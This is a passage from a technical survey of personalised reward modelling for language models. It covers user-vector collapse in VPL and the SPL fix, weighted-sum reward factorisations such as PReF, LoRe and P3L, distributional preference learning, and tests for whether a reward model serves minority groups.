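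The same kind of collapse has been reported in robotics. In *Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics*, Ballou, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke (2022) trained a policy with a vector that describes which reward function applies, so that a robot could keep a greater distance from people in a care home than in an office. The true reward functions varied in three ways, but only one of the vector's three numbers carried any information. They list several causes that earlier researchers had proposed for such collapse, including an encoder that lags behind the rest of the model, training that settles in a poor local solution, and the objective itself. These reward functions were written by designers rather than learned from preferences, so the result does not contradict Kim and Kim's claim to be the first to report the problem in preference learning.

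*VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, adjusts each user's vector after the encoder produces it. The method holds the decoder fixed and fits the vector to that user's answers for 100 steps. This can correct a vector that the shared encoder placed badly, but it can't help if the decoder has stopped using vectors, because no adjustment would then change a prediction.

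### Three checks for collapse

Kim and Kim use three measurements that a builder can copy.

The swap test runs the encoder on a person's context twice, the second time with the chosen and rejected responses exchanged in every pair. If the two vectors are the same, the encoder ignores what the person chose. On Pets, a simple dataset in which two types of user disagree only about cats and dogs, the 3-billion-parameter model passed because the swap approximately negated the means and left the variances unchanged. The 8-billion-parameter model failed because neither the means nor the variances changed.

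The number of **active units** is the number of entries in the user vector whose mean has a variance above a small threshold, here 0.005, across all users in the evaluation data. A count of zero means that all users get practically the same vector.

One way to check whether the decoder ignores the user vector is to compute the log-probability of each recorded choice twice, once with the user's own vector and once with a vector drawn from the prior. If the difference stays near zero, the user's vector isn't helping the decoder predict choices. In the collapsed VPL runs, the difference was negligible throughout training.

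The swap test and the count of active units examine the encoder, while the comparison with a random vector tests whether the predictions depend on the encoder's vector. This comparison can mislead when w is very small. The encoder's vectors may then lie far from the prior, and a random vector may do badly only because the decoder was not trained on any like it. Another user's vector is a fairer substitute, since it differs only in which user it describes. *VISTA* selects its settings with a measure of this type, subtracting the effect of steering with shuffled vectors from the effect of steering with users' own vectors.

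### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim turned the swap test into a training method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL). It makes three changes to VPL.

The first is an extra loss that rewards the encoder for mirrored vectors:

guide = ½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)).

Here μ is the list of means for a person, ℓ is the list of log-variances, and the subscript marks the same quantities after the swap. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so the loss is zero when the means are exact opposites and the variances agree. Kim and Kim set η to 0.1 and gave the whole term a weight of 0.00001. This small weight can matter because the prediction loss hardly changes the encoder in a collapsing run.

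SPL also replaces the normal distribution with a more flexible one by passing the sampled vector through two further steps. Each step shifts and rescales every number in the vector by amounts that depend on the preceding numbers and on additional output from the encoder. SPL splits this output into a part that reverses under the swap, which controls only the shift, and a part that stays the same, which controls only the scale.

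Finally, VPL's decoder concatenates z with the response's embedding, and the network has to learn how the two interact. In SPL's decoder, z sets a scale and a shift for each number in the embedding, so the interaction that changes a user's ranking is built in.

The table gives accuracy on held-out choices, with the percentage of active units in brackets. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Model and w | UF-P-2, VPL | UF-P-2, SPL | UF-P-4, VPL | UF-P-4, SPL |
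|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 0.0000003 | 62.04 (0) | 62.59 (73) | 56.91 (0) | 61.52 (77) |
| 3B, 0.000003 | 62.37 (88) | 63.28 (93) | 57.03 (0) | 61.56 (82) |
| 3B, 0.00003 | 62.29 (14) | 62.69 (70) | 57.00 (0) | 61.62 (77) |
| 8B, 0.0000003 | 62.46 (0) | 63.58 (92) | 57.25 (0) | 61.92 (94) |
| 8B, 0.000003 | 62.66 (91) | 63.71 (97) | 57.14 (0) | 62.21 (96) |
| 8B, 0.00003 | 62.54 (91) | 63.43 (90) | 57.18 (0) | 62.46 (86) |

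On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units at any weight and scored about 57%, the same as a single reward model (57.07% with the smaller language model and 57.40% with the larger). SPL scored between 61.5% and 62.5%, a gain of about five points that was stable across weights, and took less than 2% more computing time. On UF-P-2, SPL gained only about one point over a single model.

Active units did not predict accuracy. On UF-P-2 at w = 0.000003, the smaller model had 88% active units under VPL and scored 62.37%, against 62.25% for a single model. The larger one had 91% active units and scored 62.66%, against 62.59%. The vectors differed between users but barely improved accuracy. One possible reason is that the encoder also sees the prompts, so it could give different vectors to a user who labelled programming questions and a user who labelled recipes, even if it ignored which answers they chose.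 Many active units therefore show that the vector varies, but predictions must be compared to tell whether that variation is useful.

Kim and Kim's other experiments support the same reading. On UF-P-4 with the smaller model, removing the extra loss from SPL reduced the share of active units only from 82% to 79%, but reduced accuracy from 61.56% to 58.53%. With a quarter of the labels flipped, SPL without its new decoder kept 80% of its units active and scored 58.08%, while the full method scored 61.41%.

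It is harder to tell which of the three changes causes the improvement. With the larger model, SPL without the extra loss scored 62.08%, almost equal to the full method's 62.21%. The more flexible distribution alone raised VPL from about 57% to 59.10%, whereas neither the extra loss nor the new decoder helped by itself. An ordinary version of the flexible distribution, without the split into reversing and constant parts, scored about two points lower than SPL's version. The split seems to matter in both models, and the extra loss mainly in the smaller one.

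### Why the two papers' numbers do not match

On UF-P-2, VPL scored 74.75% and the single-model baseline scored 49.84% in VPL's own paper, but both scored about 62% in Kim and Kim's. The results differ mainly because of how each paper selected comparisons.

Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the helpfulness and honesty users agreed or had no preference. About 4,000 pairs per user remained, and the two users disagreed on all of them. A single reward model's prediction for such a pair is right for one user and wrong for the other, so its expected accuracy is 50%. In UF-P-4 they removed only the pairs on which all four users agreed and those on which the given user scored both responses equally. A majority of users still agreed on some of the remaining pairs, so a single model could do slightly better than chance.

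Kim and Kim describe no such filter. Their UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 sets each contain 30,839 samples per user type, several times as many as Poddar and colleagues kept, so the data probably still included pairs on which the types agree. A single model can get those pairs right, so knowing the user's type raises average accuracy only through the pairs on which types differ. Kim and Kim also used different language models and never ran VPL at the weight of 0 that produced the original UF-P results.

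Both sets of results can be correct. In the filtered data, every context pair reveals the user's type, so a model gains nothing by ignoring the vector. In unfiltered data, a context may reveal nothing about the user's type. If one pair in ten is divergent, 43% of contexts with eight random pairs contain no divergent pair, so the encoder has nothing to learn from them and the decoder receives an uninformative vector. Ordinary preference data resemble the unfiltered set more closely, so a builder should expect this problem, but can reduce it by choosing context pairs on which people are known to disagree.

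### The reversed person does not exist

SPL's extra loss relies on an imaginary user who reverses every choice a real user makes. In the running example, the reverse of a user who likes detail values truth at −3 and detail at −2, and so prefers false answers to true ones. No group in the population resembles this imaginary user, because the real minority differs from the majority only on length.

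The mirrored vectors that inspired the method came from Pets, where the problem does not show. In the dataset as Poddar and colleagues built it, the context contains only comparisons of cats and dogs. Swapping the labels of someone who prefers dogs gives exactly the choices of someone who prefers cats, the dataset's other group. The change of sign in the healthy run may therefore reflect the dataset as much as any general property of a good user vector.

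An encoder can pass the swap test without distinguishing real groups. In the running example, users who like detail and users who like brevity both prefer a true answer to a false one. An encoder that encoded only whether the context favoured truth would give very different vectors to a real user and to the same user with every preference reversed, but it would give both groups the same vector. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence of success, though failing it is strong evidence of collapse.

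Kim and Kim justify their design partly by a consistency condition, under which the model should predict opposite choices for a vector and its mirror image. If the decoder obeyed this on every pair, the mirror image of a detail lover's vector would belong to an unrealistic user who likes short, false answers. Real users who like brevity would need a vector that keeps the detail lovers' component for truth and reverses only the component for length. The truth component would be identical for all real users, so it would add to the KL penalty during training without distinguishing them.

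The training procedure does not enforce the condition this strictly, because the extra loss applies only to the encoder and the decoder never trains on the imaginary reversed person's choices. The decoder can learn from real users that truth is always worth 3 and use the vector only for length. The reversed person is best understood as a way to make the encoder respond to which answer was chosen. Swapping choices only on divergent pairs would produce people who could exist, but the builder would first need to know which pairs are divergent.

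### Collapse in robot control

The appendix by Kalra and colleagues describes a numerical failure behind the collapse they report when comparing VPL with P3L in simulated control tasks. In two environments, a simulated humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen, the encoder began to output "not a number" values for the means, which stopped training. A smaller context often fixed this. A model that collapses in the usual sense trains smoothly, with no sign that anything is wrong.

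Their accuracy figures are better evidence that VPL ignored its vector. VPL scored within four points of a single reward model in all six settings, and lower in five. The clearest case is the simplest kitchen task, where one simulated user wanted the robot to open the microwave and the other wanted it to move the kettle. Over five runs, VPL's accuracy averaged 63% for the first user and 38% for the second, with a standard deviation of about 39 points for each. The average over both users was 50.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8. In nearly every run, the model lost about as much accuracy for one user as it gained for the other, as a model does when it makes the same prediction for both.

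P3L reached 100% on this task when given the annotators' identities, which VPL also had, so the choices did contain the information. However, the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, and their version of VPL required a fixed number of context pairs, so VPL's failure may be partly due to how it was implemented or tuned.

### Codes and descriptions in place of a vector

Gong and colleagues' latent preference coding (2025) represents a person's preferences with discrete codes from a limited set instead of a vector of freely varying numbers. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) keeps a variational vector but builds its prior from the Gumbel-Softmax distribution, a smooth approximation to choosing one item from a list. Such a prior suits a population of separate groups better than a single bell curve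 does.

Using discrete codes does not prevent collapse. The encoder can assign every user the same code, or the decoder can score responses the same way under every code, as when two models in a mixture become copies of each other. Identifying one of K equally common codes also takes log K nats (1.39 for K = 4), so if training penalizes the information the code carries, ignoring the code can still give a lower loss.

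How the decoder uses the representation matters at least as much as its form. The federated method's formula for a conditioned model adds a correction to the scores of options A and B that depends only on the user's vector, not on the content of the responses. The vector by itself could therefore express a habit of picking the first option but not a preference for short responses.

The other alternative is to describe the user in text. Nam and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a language model to summarise a user's preferences, and Kim and Kim cite this work as evidence that compressing rich textual preferences into a single vector is very hard. A summary such as "prefers short answers but will not accept errors" keeps separate two facts that a vector might blend. A reward model can ignore a summary as easily as a vector, but with a summary this is simple to check by changing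 "short" to "detailed" and seeing whether the ranking of the two true answers reverses.

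## Describing users by a few shared reward directions, or disagreement by a spread

A reward model that receives a user vector may ignore it, as VPL often did. A more constrained design represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, so people differ only in their weights. Another design needs no information about the person and gives each response a spread of possible rewards instead of a single number. A wide spread marks a response that people may value differently.

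### A weighted sum of shared functions

For person h and response a, the reward is

r_h(a) = w_h1 f₁(a) + … + w_hJ f_J(a),

where f₁ to f_J are the shared functions and w_h1 to w_hJ are the person's weights. The probability that h prefers a to b is still σ(r_h(a) − r_h(b)). Researchers also call the shared functions directions, since each person becomes a point in a space with one axis per function. A mixture averages the probabilities that several reward models predict, whereas this form adds up rewards first and computes one probability from the total.

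Suppose an assistant's answers vary in detail and warmth. Let f₁ be 1 for a detailed answer and 0 for a short one, and f₂ be 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a cool one. The last three columns give the probability that each user picks the first answer named.

| User | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Detailed and cool over short and warm | Detailed and warm over short and warm | Detailed and warm over detailed and cool |
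|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Ben | −1 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

When two answers differ only in detail and warmth, two numbers per user determine which one the user prefers, whatever the question. We can therefore learn a lot about a person from a few choices, provided that the shared reward functions cover what the person cares about.

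### Learning the functions, then a new person's weights

Builders usually don't know the functions in advance. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learn them from comparisons that carry an annotator identifier. Their method, PReF, trains one network to output J numbers for each response and gives every training user a list of J weights. Because the functions and weights multiply each other, training can settle on a poor solution, such as weights that carry no information about the user. PReF reduces the risk in two steps:

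1. Arrange the labels in a table with one row per person and one column per pair of responses. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the few row and column patterns whose products best reproduce the table, and use these as starting values.
2. Adjust the functions and weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

The penalty is necessary because doubling a function and halving everybody's weight on it changes no prediction. The data also cannot identify the directions, because "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth" would give the same predictions as detail and warmth if the weights were adjusted (Ana's would become 1.25 and 0.75). A builder should therefore check what a fitted direction means before naming it. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the responses at the two ends of each direction, and some labels,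 such as conciseness against elaborateness, resembled the attributes they had used to build the data.

For a new person, PReF keeps the functions fixed and finds the weights by logistic regression, which has no poor local solutions. Suppose someone twice picks a detailed answer over an equally warm short one. Without a penalty, the best weight on detail would be infinite. With a penalty of half the squared weight, it is 0.67, and the predicted probability of choosing detail again is 0.66. If the person picks the detailed answer ten times out of ten, the weight is 1.63 and the probability is 0.84.

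PReF also chooses the questions. It picks the pair of responses whose predicted reward gap is most uncertain given the answers so far, so after several questions about detail, the next would be about warmth. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 84 simulated users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes such as length. After 5, 10 and 20 answers from a new user, PReF scored 77%, 83% and 85%, against 78%, 80% and 80% for VPL and 56%, 59% and 61% for PAL, the method with shared prototypes. These figures are described in the paper's text as the reward model's accuracy in classifying choices, but in the caption as win rates for the trained system, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute values. PReF's larger gains from additional answers make sense because it refits the weights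 to all the answers, whereas VPL's encoder produces a user vector in one pass.

In a study with 28 volunteers, each person compared 30 pairs of answers. PReF fitted the weights to the first 15 choices. In the other 15 pairs, the volunteers preferred a personalised answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, since the shared functions came entirely from simulated users. But part of the gain could come from changes that most people like, so answers fitted to a different volunteer would have been a stricter control.

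The method needs choices from several people on the same pairs, which is a serious practical limit. Shenfeld and colleagues say that most available datasets lack this overlap, which makes the learning problem ill-posed. PRISM, for example, has almost none, so they added labels from language models that imitated its participants.

### Weights that must add up to one

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same sum but requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Ben could then not have a weight of −1 on detail, so one of the functions would have to reward short answers. If the two functions were Ana's and Ben's own rewards, Cleo would have weights of 2/3 and 1/3. A user with weights of 2 on both detail and warmth would not lie between Ana and Ben, so they would need a third function.

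LoRe represents each response by a fixed list of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model and learns a linear map from that list to the shared functions. For new users, it learns only the weights. The table gives the percentage of new users' held-out choices that each method predicted correctly, using PersonalLLM's most divided setting and Reddit's larger training set.

| Data | Answers from each new user | Single model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
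|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated users | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| Reddit summaries, paid annotators | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM, participants in 75 countries | about 4 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

The first row favours LoRe because the experimenters gave each simulated user a reward of the form LoRe assumes, a weighted sum of ten existing reward models' scores, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

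The PRISM result is more impressive and harder to explain. If LoRe gave everyone the same weights, it would be a linear function of the same 4,096 numbers, just like the single model. Its ten-point gain must therefore come either from fitting weights to about four answers per person or from some difference in training. Giving each person someone else's weights would help separate these explanations.

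A later comparison, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), did not confirm the advantage of weighted sums over VPL. It ran PAL, VPL, PReF and LoRe on the same response embeddings with about 2.8 million parameters each, and VPL performed best. The test scored the text each method picked from 64 candidates by its overlap with a reference text, so the results are not directly comparable with those for predicting choices. Still, the best evidence for weighted sums over VPL comes from the developers of weighted-sum methods.

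### Directions from anonymous comparisons

Luo and colleagues introduced decomposed reward models in 2025, which find the directions without knowing who made each choice. They represent each comparison as the difference between the descriptions of the chosen and rejected responses, and extract perpendicular directions from these differences. Kalra and colleagues explain that this work used descriptions from large pretrained language models and tested only how well it predicted choices. Their own method, P3L, extends the idea to control tasks, where such models are often unavailable, and also trains policies. Its steps are:

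1. Train an encoder that turns each recorded behaviour into a list of numbers. Two partly hidden copies of the same recording should get similar lists, and different recordings should get different ones.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the differences between chosen and rejected behaviours vary most, and keep a preset number of them.
3. Keep each direction d_i together with its reverse, since one user may want more of what another wants less of.
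4. Ask a new user for choices and give direction i a weight proportional to exp(average of log σ(d_i · Δ)), where Δ is the chosen description minus the rejected one.
5. Train a policy on the weighted sum.

The formula in step 4 uses an average, so more answers make the weights more reliable but not more extreme. Suppose a user always picks the more detailed of two answers that differ by one unit in detail and not at all in warmth. The directions for detail, brevity, warmth and coolness get weights of 0.37, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.25. Warmth and coolness cancel, which leaves a net weight of 0.23 on detail whether the user answered one question or a hundred. These weights rank the two answers correctly but give the user's choice a predicted probability of only 0.56.

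If annotator identities are available, P3L can use them in step 1 to bring together behaviours that the same person chose. Without them, it predicted new users' choices with 72% to 94% accuracy across six simulated tasks, compared with 50% to 76% for a single reward model. These users answered between 15 and 250 questions, so some of the tests used more than "a few answers". On the simulated humanoid, 250 answers raised accuracy by less than two percentage points over the single model.

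The trained policies show a problem that does not appear in these accuracies. In one kitchen task, three simulated users wanted a robot arm to open a microwave, move a kettle or flip a light switch.

| User's goal | Accuracy with identities | Task success with identities | Accuracy without identities | Task success without identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 84% | 53% | 84% | 70% |
| Kettle | 83% | 90% | 80% | 3% |
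| Light switch | 85% | 97% | 84% | 0% |

Without user identities, the reward model predicted all three users' choices about equally well, but the resulting policies worked almost only for the first user. One possible reason is that a reward direction can separate the recorded behaviours without giving the completed task the highest reward. A builder should therefore check the policy for every group, even if the reward model predicts each group's choices accurately.

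### Weights inferred inside a transformer

Sun and colleagues also assume that reward is a weighted sum, but over known features of the responses. Their one-layer transformer performs in-context reward adaptation, which means it predicts a person's next choice from their past comparisons without a separate fit for that person. It multiplies each feature difference by +1 or −1 according to the choice, averages the results, and converts the average into weights with one matrix learned from other people's comparisons.

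The fixed matrix causes the proven bias. Suppose each past pair differs by one unit in one feature. For true weights of 1, 2 and 4, the average over that feature's pairs approaches 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96, because choices become nearly certain as the weight grows. A multiplier that is right for a weight of 2 turns a weight of 1 into 1.2 and a weight of 4 into 2.5. Someone with a weight of 4 on detail and 1 on warmth would then appear to care about warmth half as much as about detail, instead of a quarter as much. If this person is offered one more unit of detail for three fewer of warmth, the true gap is +1, but the model predicts −1.1.

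Recording response times, as they propose, can remove this bias. Logistic regression on the choices alone can also remove it, because it does not use the same multiplier for every person.

### How a weighted sum loses people

A model with too few reward directions can lose even a preference that everyone shares. Suppose answers vary equally and independently in detail and warmth, and the model has only one direction to describe Ana, Ben and Cleo. An SVD of their reward gaps keeps detail, whose average squared weight is 2, and drops warmth, whose average is 1.75. For a warm and a cool answer that are equally detailed, the model then predicts a probability of 0.50 for each user, although all three prefer the warm one.

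More reward functions help, but each one adds a weight to estimate for every new person. With 40 labels per person, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six functions. They suggest choosing the number by looking at how much each direction explains in the SVD and stopping where the values level off.

That rule works against small groups, since a direction's rank depends on how many people vary along it as well as how strongly they feel. Suppose 5% of users have a weight of 2 on plain language and the other 95% don't care about it. On humour, half of all users have a weight of +0.5 and half have −0.5. If answers vary equally in both respects, the average squared weight is 0.20 for plain language and 0.25 for humour. The mild difference over humour therefore ranks above the 5%'s strong preference for plain language, and the builder may leave out the plain-language direction by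 stopping early. P3L has the further problem, described earlier, that its directions mostly follow variation in the recordings.

A person's weights can also settle on one direction too soon. Suppose LoRe's two functions are Ana's and Ben's rewards, and Cleo once picks the short, warm answer over the detailed, cool one. Ben's function scores her pick 3 higher than the other answer and Ana's scores it 1.5 lower, so the best fit gives Ben's function all the weight, although Cleo would pick each answer half the time. After the same choice, PReF's penalty, at the strength used above, gives her weights of −0.34 on detail and +0.34 on warmth, which later choices can correct more easily.

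P3L's weights depend on the scale of the descriptions. If one direction agrees with 70% of a user's choices and another with 60%, each by a gap of g, the ratio of their weights is e^(0.1g). That ratio is 1.1 for a gap of 1 but about 150 for a gap of 50, where the second preference has almost no weight.

Finally, the shared functions can become copies of each other. LoRe then becomes a single reward model, because any weighted average of identical functions is the same function. PReF's weights are unrestricted, so people could still differ in how strong their preferences are, or have the whole ranking reversed, but they could not differ in how they weigh detail against warmth.

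### A spread of rewards for each response

All these methods need to learn something about the person at some point, but distributional preference learning (DPL) uses only anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced DPL alongside their Borda count theorem. It estimates how a response's reward varies with hidden context, such as who is judging.

The mean-and-variance form gives each response a normal distribution with mean m(a) and standard deviation s(a). If an annotator chose a over b, the loss is

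−log Φ((m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a mean gap of 1, the model predicts that a wins 92% of the time if both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% if both are 2.

The categorical form fixes n evenly spaced reward values, u₁ to u_n, and learns the probability of each value for each response. Its loss is

−log Σ_i Σ_j p(u_i | a) p(u_j | b) t_ij,

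where t_ij is 1 if u_i is larger than u_j, 0 if it is smaller and ½ if they are equal. Unlike a bell curve, this form can have two peaks, one for people who love a response and one for people who dislike it.

To test distributional preference learning (DPL), Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered responses from 0 to 1. A response below 0.8 was worth its number to everyone. A response above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or zero, with equal probability. DPL correctly estimated a wide spread of values for responses above 0.8.

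To summarise a whole dataset, they use the explained variance:

r² = variance of m(a) across responses / (variance of m(a) across responses + average of s(a)²).

A value of 1 means the response alone determines the reward, and lower values mean hidden context matters more. In the running example, the four average rewards (4.6, 3.4, 1.6 and 0.4) have a variance of 2.61, and each response's reward has a variance of 0.64 across users. A model that recovered these values would have an r² of 2.61 / (2.61 + 0.64), or 0.80.

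Siththaranjan and colleagues computed the measure on the helpfulness and harmlessness data described earlier:

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance form | r², categorical form |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both forms gave the lowest r² on the combined data, where annotators followed two different objectives. But the two forms' values differ by up to 0.26 on the same data, so r² is comparable only between datasets fitted in the same way. No r² value is low enough to prove that groups exist.

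The categorical model preferred jailbroken responses in 32% of cases. Scoring each response by the 0.01 quantile of its reward distribution, a pessimistic estimate that the reward exceeds 99% of the time, reduced this to 13% with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

### Why a spread cannot serve a given person

A spread shows that people value a response differently, but not who values it more or how their rewards for one response relate to their rewards for another. In the running example, the detailed true answer is worth 5 to 80% of users and 3 to the rest, while the short true answer is worth 3 to the first group and 5 to the second. DPL draws the two rewards independently, so the detailed answer wins in 64% of draws, loses in 4% and ties in 32%. If ties are split evenly, it wins 80% of the time, which is the right share if everyone always picks the answer they value more. But the model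 represents nearly a third of users as indifferent, when every real user has a preference.

The same limitation makes disagreement harder to detect. If all responses have the same standard deviation, as these four do, the mean-and-variance form is a single reward model with normally distributed errors, and careless annotators who don't really disagree could produce the same fit. A wide spread is a reason to collect several labels per person, which can distinguish carelessness from disagreement.

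Even a perfect spread gives the same scores to everyone. A user who likes brevity and a user who likes detail would see the same ranking whether the system used the mean or a low quantile. In later tests by Kim and Kim, DPL predicted users' choices about as well as a single reward model:

| Data and language model | Single model | DPL | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 3B | 57.5% | 62.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
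| Pets, 8B | 60.7% | 61.0% | 75.3% | 100.0% |
| UF-P-4, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| UF-P-4, 8B | 57.4% | 57.7% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

On Pets, where users disagreed only about cats and dogs, a working user vector gave much higher accuracy than a spread. On UF-P-4, where VPL's vector had collapsed, neither improved accuracy. These results don't count against DPL as a detector, since Siththaranjan and colleagues did not design it for personalisation.

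### Choosing a representation

DPL suits a developer who has only anonymous comparisons and wants to find where people may disagree or to avoid responses that some may strongly dislike. A weighted sum is better when the system must adapt to individuals and can ask each one some questions, particularly if people's tastes combine a few common concerns. Hard groups are easier to explain and may need fewer labels per new person when the population divides into separate camps.

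| Representation | Data it needs | What it can output | How it collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | Pooled comparisons | One ranking for everybody | It has only one mode from the start; it averages opposed groups or follows the larger one |
| Mixture of reward models | Several labels per person, or rankings and votes rich enough to identify the groups | A ranking for each group and the groups' weights | Models become copies, or one loses its members |
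| User vector | Linked choices from each person, in training and in use | A ranking for each person | The vector carries no information, or the reward model ignores it |
| Weighted sum of shared functions | Linked choices, preferably on shared pairs; P3L needs links only for new users | A ranking for each person after some questions | Functions become copies, everyone gets the same weights, or a small group's direction is missing |
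| Spread of rewards | Pooled comparisons | One ranking, average or cautious, with a warning where rewards vary | Spreads become equal or shrink to zero, which leaves a single reward model |

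## Testing whether a reward model has collapsed

A collapsed reward model can do well on ordinary held-out comparisons, because most comparisons do not divide people. In the running example, 80% of users like detailed answers, 20% like short ones, and everyone wants true ones. Suppose the six pairs of answers appear equally often and people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose also that there are two models, a collapsed one that ranks the answers for everyone as the 80% would, and one that represents both groups and uses the correct group for each user.

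| Share of choices predicted correctly | Collapsed model | Model with both groups |
|---|---|---|
| All users, all pairs | 85% | 90% |
| The 20%, all pairs | 64% | 90% |
| All users, divergent pairs | 73% | 88% |
| The 20%, divergent pairs | 12% | 88% |

The first row is no cause for concern, while the last shows total failure. The tests below work towards the last row, then cover cases where the builder does not know the groups.

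| Test | What it needs | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy for each group | Test users whose group the builder knows | The model fails a group | Whether the groups simply agree on most test pairs |
| 2. Accuracy on divergent pairs | Groups, and pairs that divide them | The model ignores who is choosing | Whether other, untested groups exist |
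| 3. Pairwise calibration | Several people's votes on each pair | The reward functions lean too far one way | Which people each function describes |
| 4. Recovery of planted groups | Simulated annotators | The method misses groups even in easy conditions | Whether it would find real ones |
| 5. Comparison with a survey | Survey answers from the population | The model's opinions are far from people's | Whether it represents more than one group |

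For tests 1 and 2, the builder should split each test user's comparisons into two parts. The model infers the user's group or vector from the first part and predicts the user's choices in the second. If the model has a user vector, the builder can first run two quick checks described earlier, the swap test and the count of active units.

### Accuracy for each group

Overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the test data. For the single reward model that Chakraborty and colleagues trained on a 10:1 mixture, the earlier figures of 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority combine to

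(10 × 71.6 + 1 × 42) / 11 = 68.9%.

Even a large improvement in the minority's accuracy would barely change overall accuracy. If a better model raised the minority's accuracy from 42% to 62%, overall accuracy would rise to 70.7%. With 1,100 test comparisons, the standard error of that figure is about 1.4 points, so a builder who watched only overall accuracy could miss the improvement.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies, here 42%. Unlike overall accuracy, it does not depend on how many comparisons each group supplied to the test set. But with many small groups, one will score poorly by chance. If 20 groups have a true accuracy of 70% and each supplies 50 comparisons, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 58% on average. The builder can avoid this bias by finding the worst group on half the test data and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

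The group labels need to come from outside the model under test, because a collapsed mixture assigns everybody to the same group, which makes its group accuracy equal to its overall accuracy. A screening question such as "do you usually prefer short answers?" gives an independent label. Without labels, the builder can plot the model's accuracy for each person. A cluster of people for whom the model does worse than chance suggests that it has learned another group's preferences.

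### Accuracy on divergent pairs

Poddar and colleagues tested a single reward model on Pets, a dataset in which two simulated users disagree only about cats and dogs. The full dataset also includes two other animals, one that both users rank first and one that both rank last. The single model scored 94.92% on the full dataset. On a version with only the pairs the users disagree on, a single model scored 63.27%. VPL scored 100% on both versions.

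The full score was the same in all three training runs. This fits a model that gets every agreed pair right and follows the more common preference on the rest. The researchers say the data were unbalanced, which is why a single model could beat chance on the divergent pairs.

With two equal groups, it could not have done so. Take a pair on which group 1 always chooses a and group 2 always chooses b. A model that does not know the user predicts a with some probability q, the same for everybody. It is right with probability q for group 1 and 1 − q for group 2, so its accuracy is

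½ q + ½ (1 − q) = ½,

whatever q is. The limit stays at 50% if people sometimes choose against their preference, provided both groups do so equally often. If group 1 makes up a share w of the data, the accuracy is w q + (1 − w)(1 − q), which is at most the larger group's share. The best possible score without knowing the user is therefore 80% for an 80/20 split, or 73% if people choose as inconsistently as in the table above.

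The proof also provides a check that doesn't require balanced data. On pairs where the two groups have exactly opposite preferences, their accuracies add up to 100% for any model that ignores the user, so a sum well above 100% means the model has information about who is choosing. This may come from the prompt if the two groups ask different questions. Having both groups judge the same pairs rules this out.

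The sum of the two groups' accuracies also limits how many pairs in a test set they can be opposed on. A model can match both groups on a pair where they agree but only one where they are opposed, so the sum can't exceed 200% minus the share of opposed pairs. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single model on equal groups, it scored 66.8% for one and 70.4% for the other, 137% in total. If both groups judged the same kind of pairs, they were opposed on at most about 63% of them. The minority's 42% accuracy at 10:1 is therefore an average over opposed and agreed pairs, and accuracy on the opposed pairs alone was probably lower.

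Finding divergent pairs among real people is harder, because disagreement between two annotators is weak evidence of a division. As shown earlier, one mild preference shared by everyone can produce the same vote shares as an 80/20 split of strong, opposed preferences, so two annotators disagree 39% of the time in both populations. A builder who tests on the most disputed pairs will therefore collect many close calls along with the real divisions. If group labels exist, the builder can use some of the people to identify divergent pairs and the others to test the model on those pairs.

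*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares the scores that models gave to 500 items with human preference ratings, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. One 70-billion-parameter reward model had a correlation of 0.246 on all the items and 0.108 on the 325 with the most disagreement. For scores from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation fell from 0.431 to 0.271. A model that represents only one group would produce such a drop. But disputed items also tend to have average ratings near the middle, and a narrow range of ratings lowers the correlation for any model, so the drop alone doesn't show that a model has collapsed.

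### Pairwise calibration

The first two tests need groups. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose one that needs only several people's votes on each pair. It applies to a set of reward functions r₁ to r_K with weights α₁ to α_K. For a pair of responses, let p* be the share of people who prefer a to b, and let

p̂ = the total weight of the functions with r_k(a) > r_k(b).

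The set is perfectly calibrated if p̂ = p* for every pair. Its calibration error is the average of (p̂ − p*)² over prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model.

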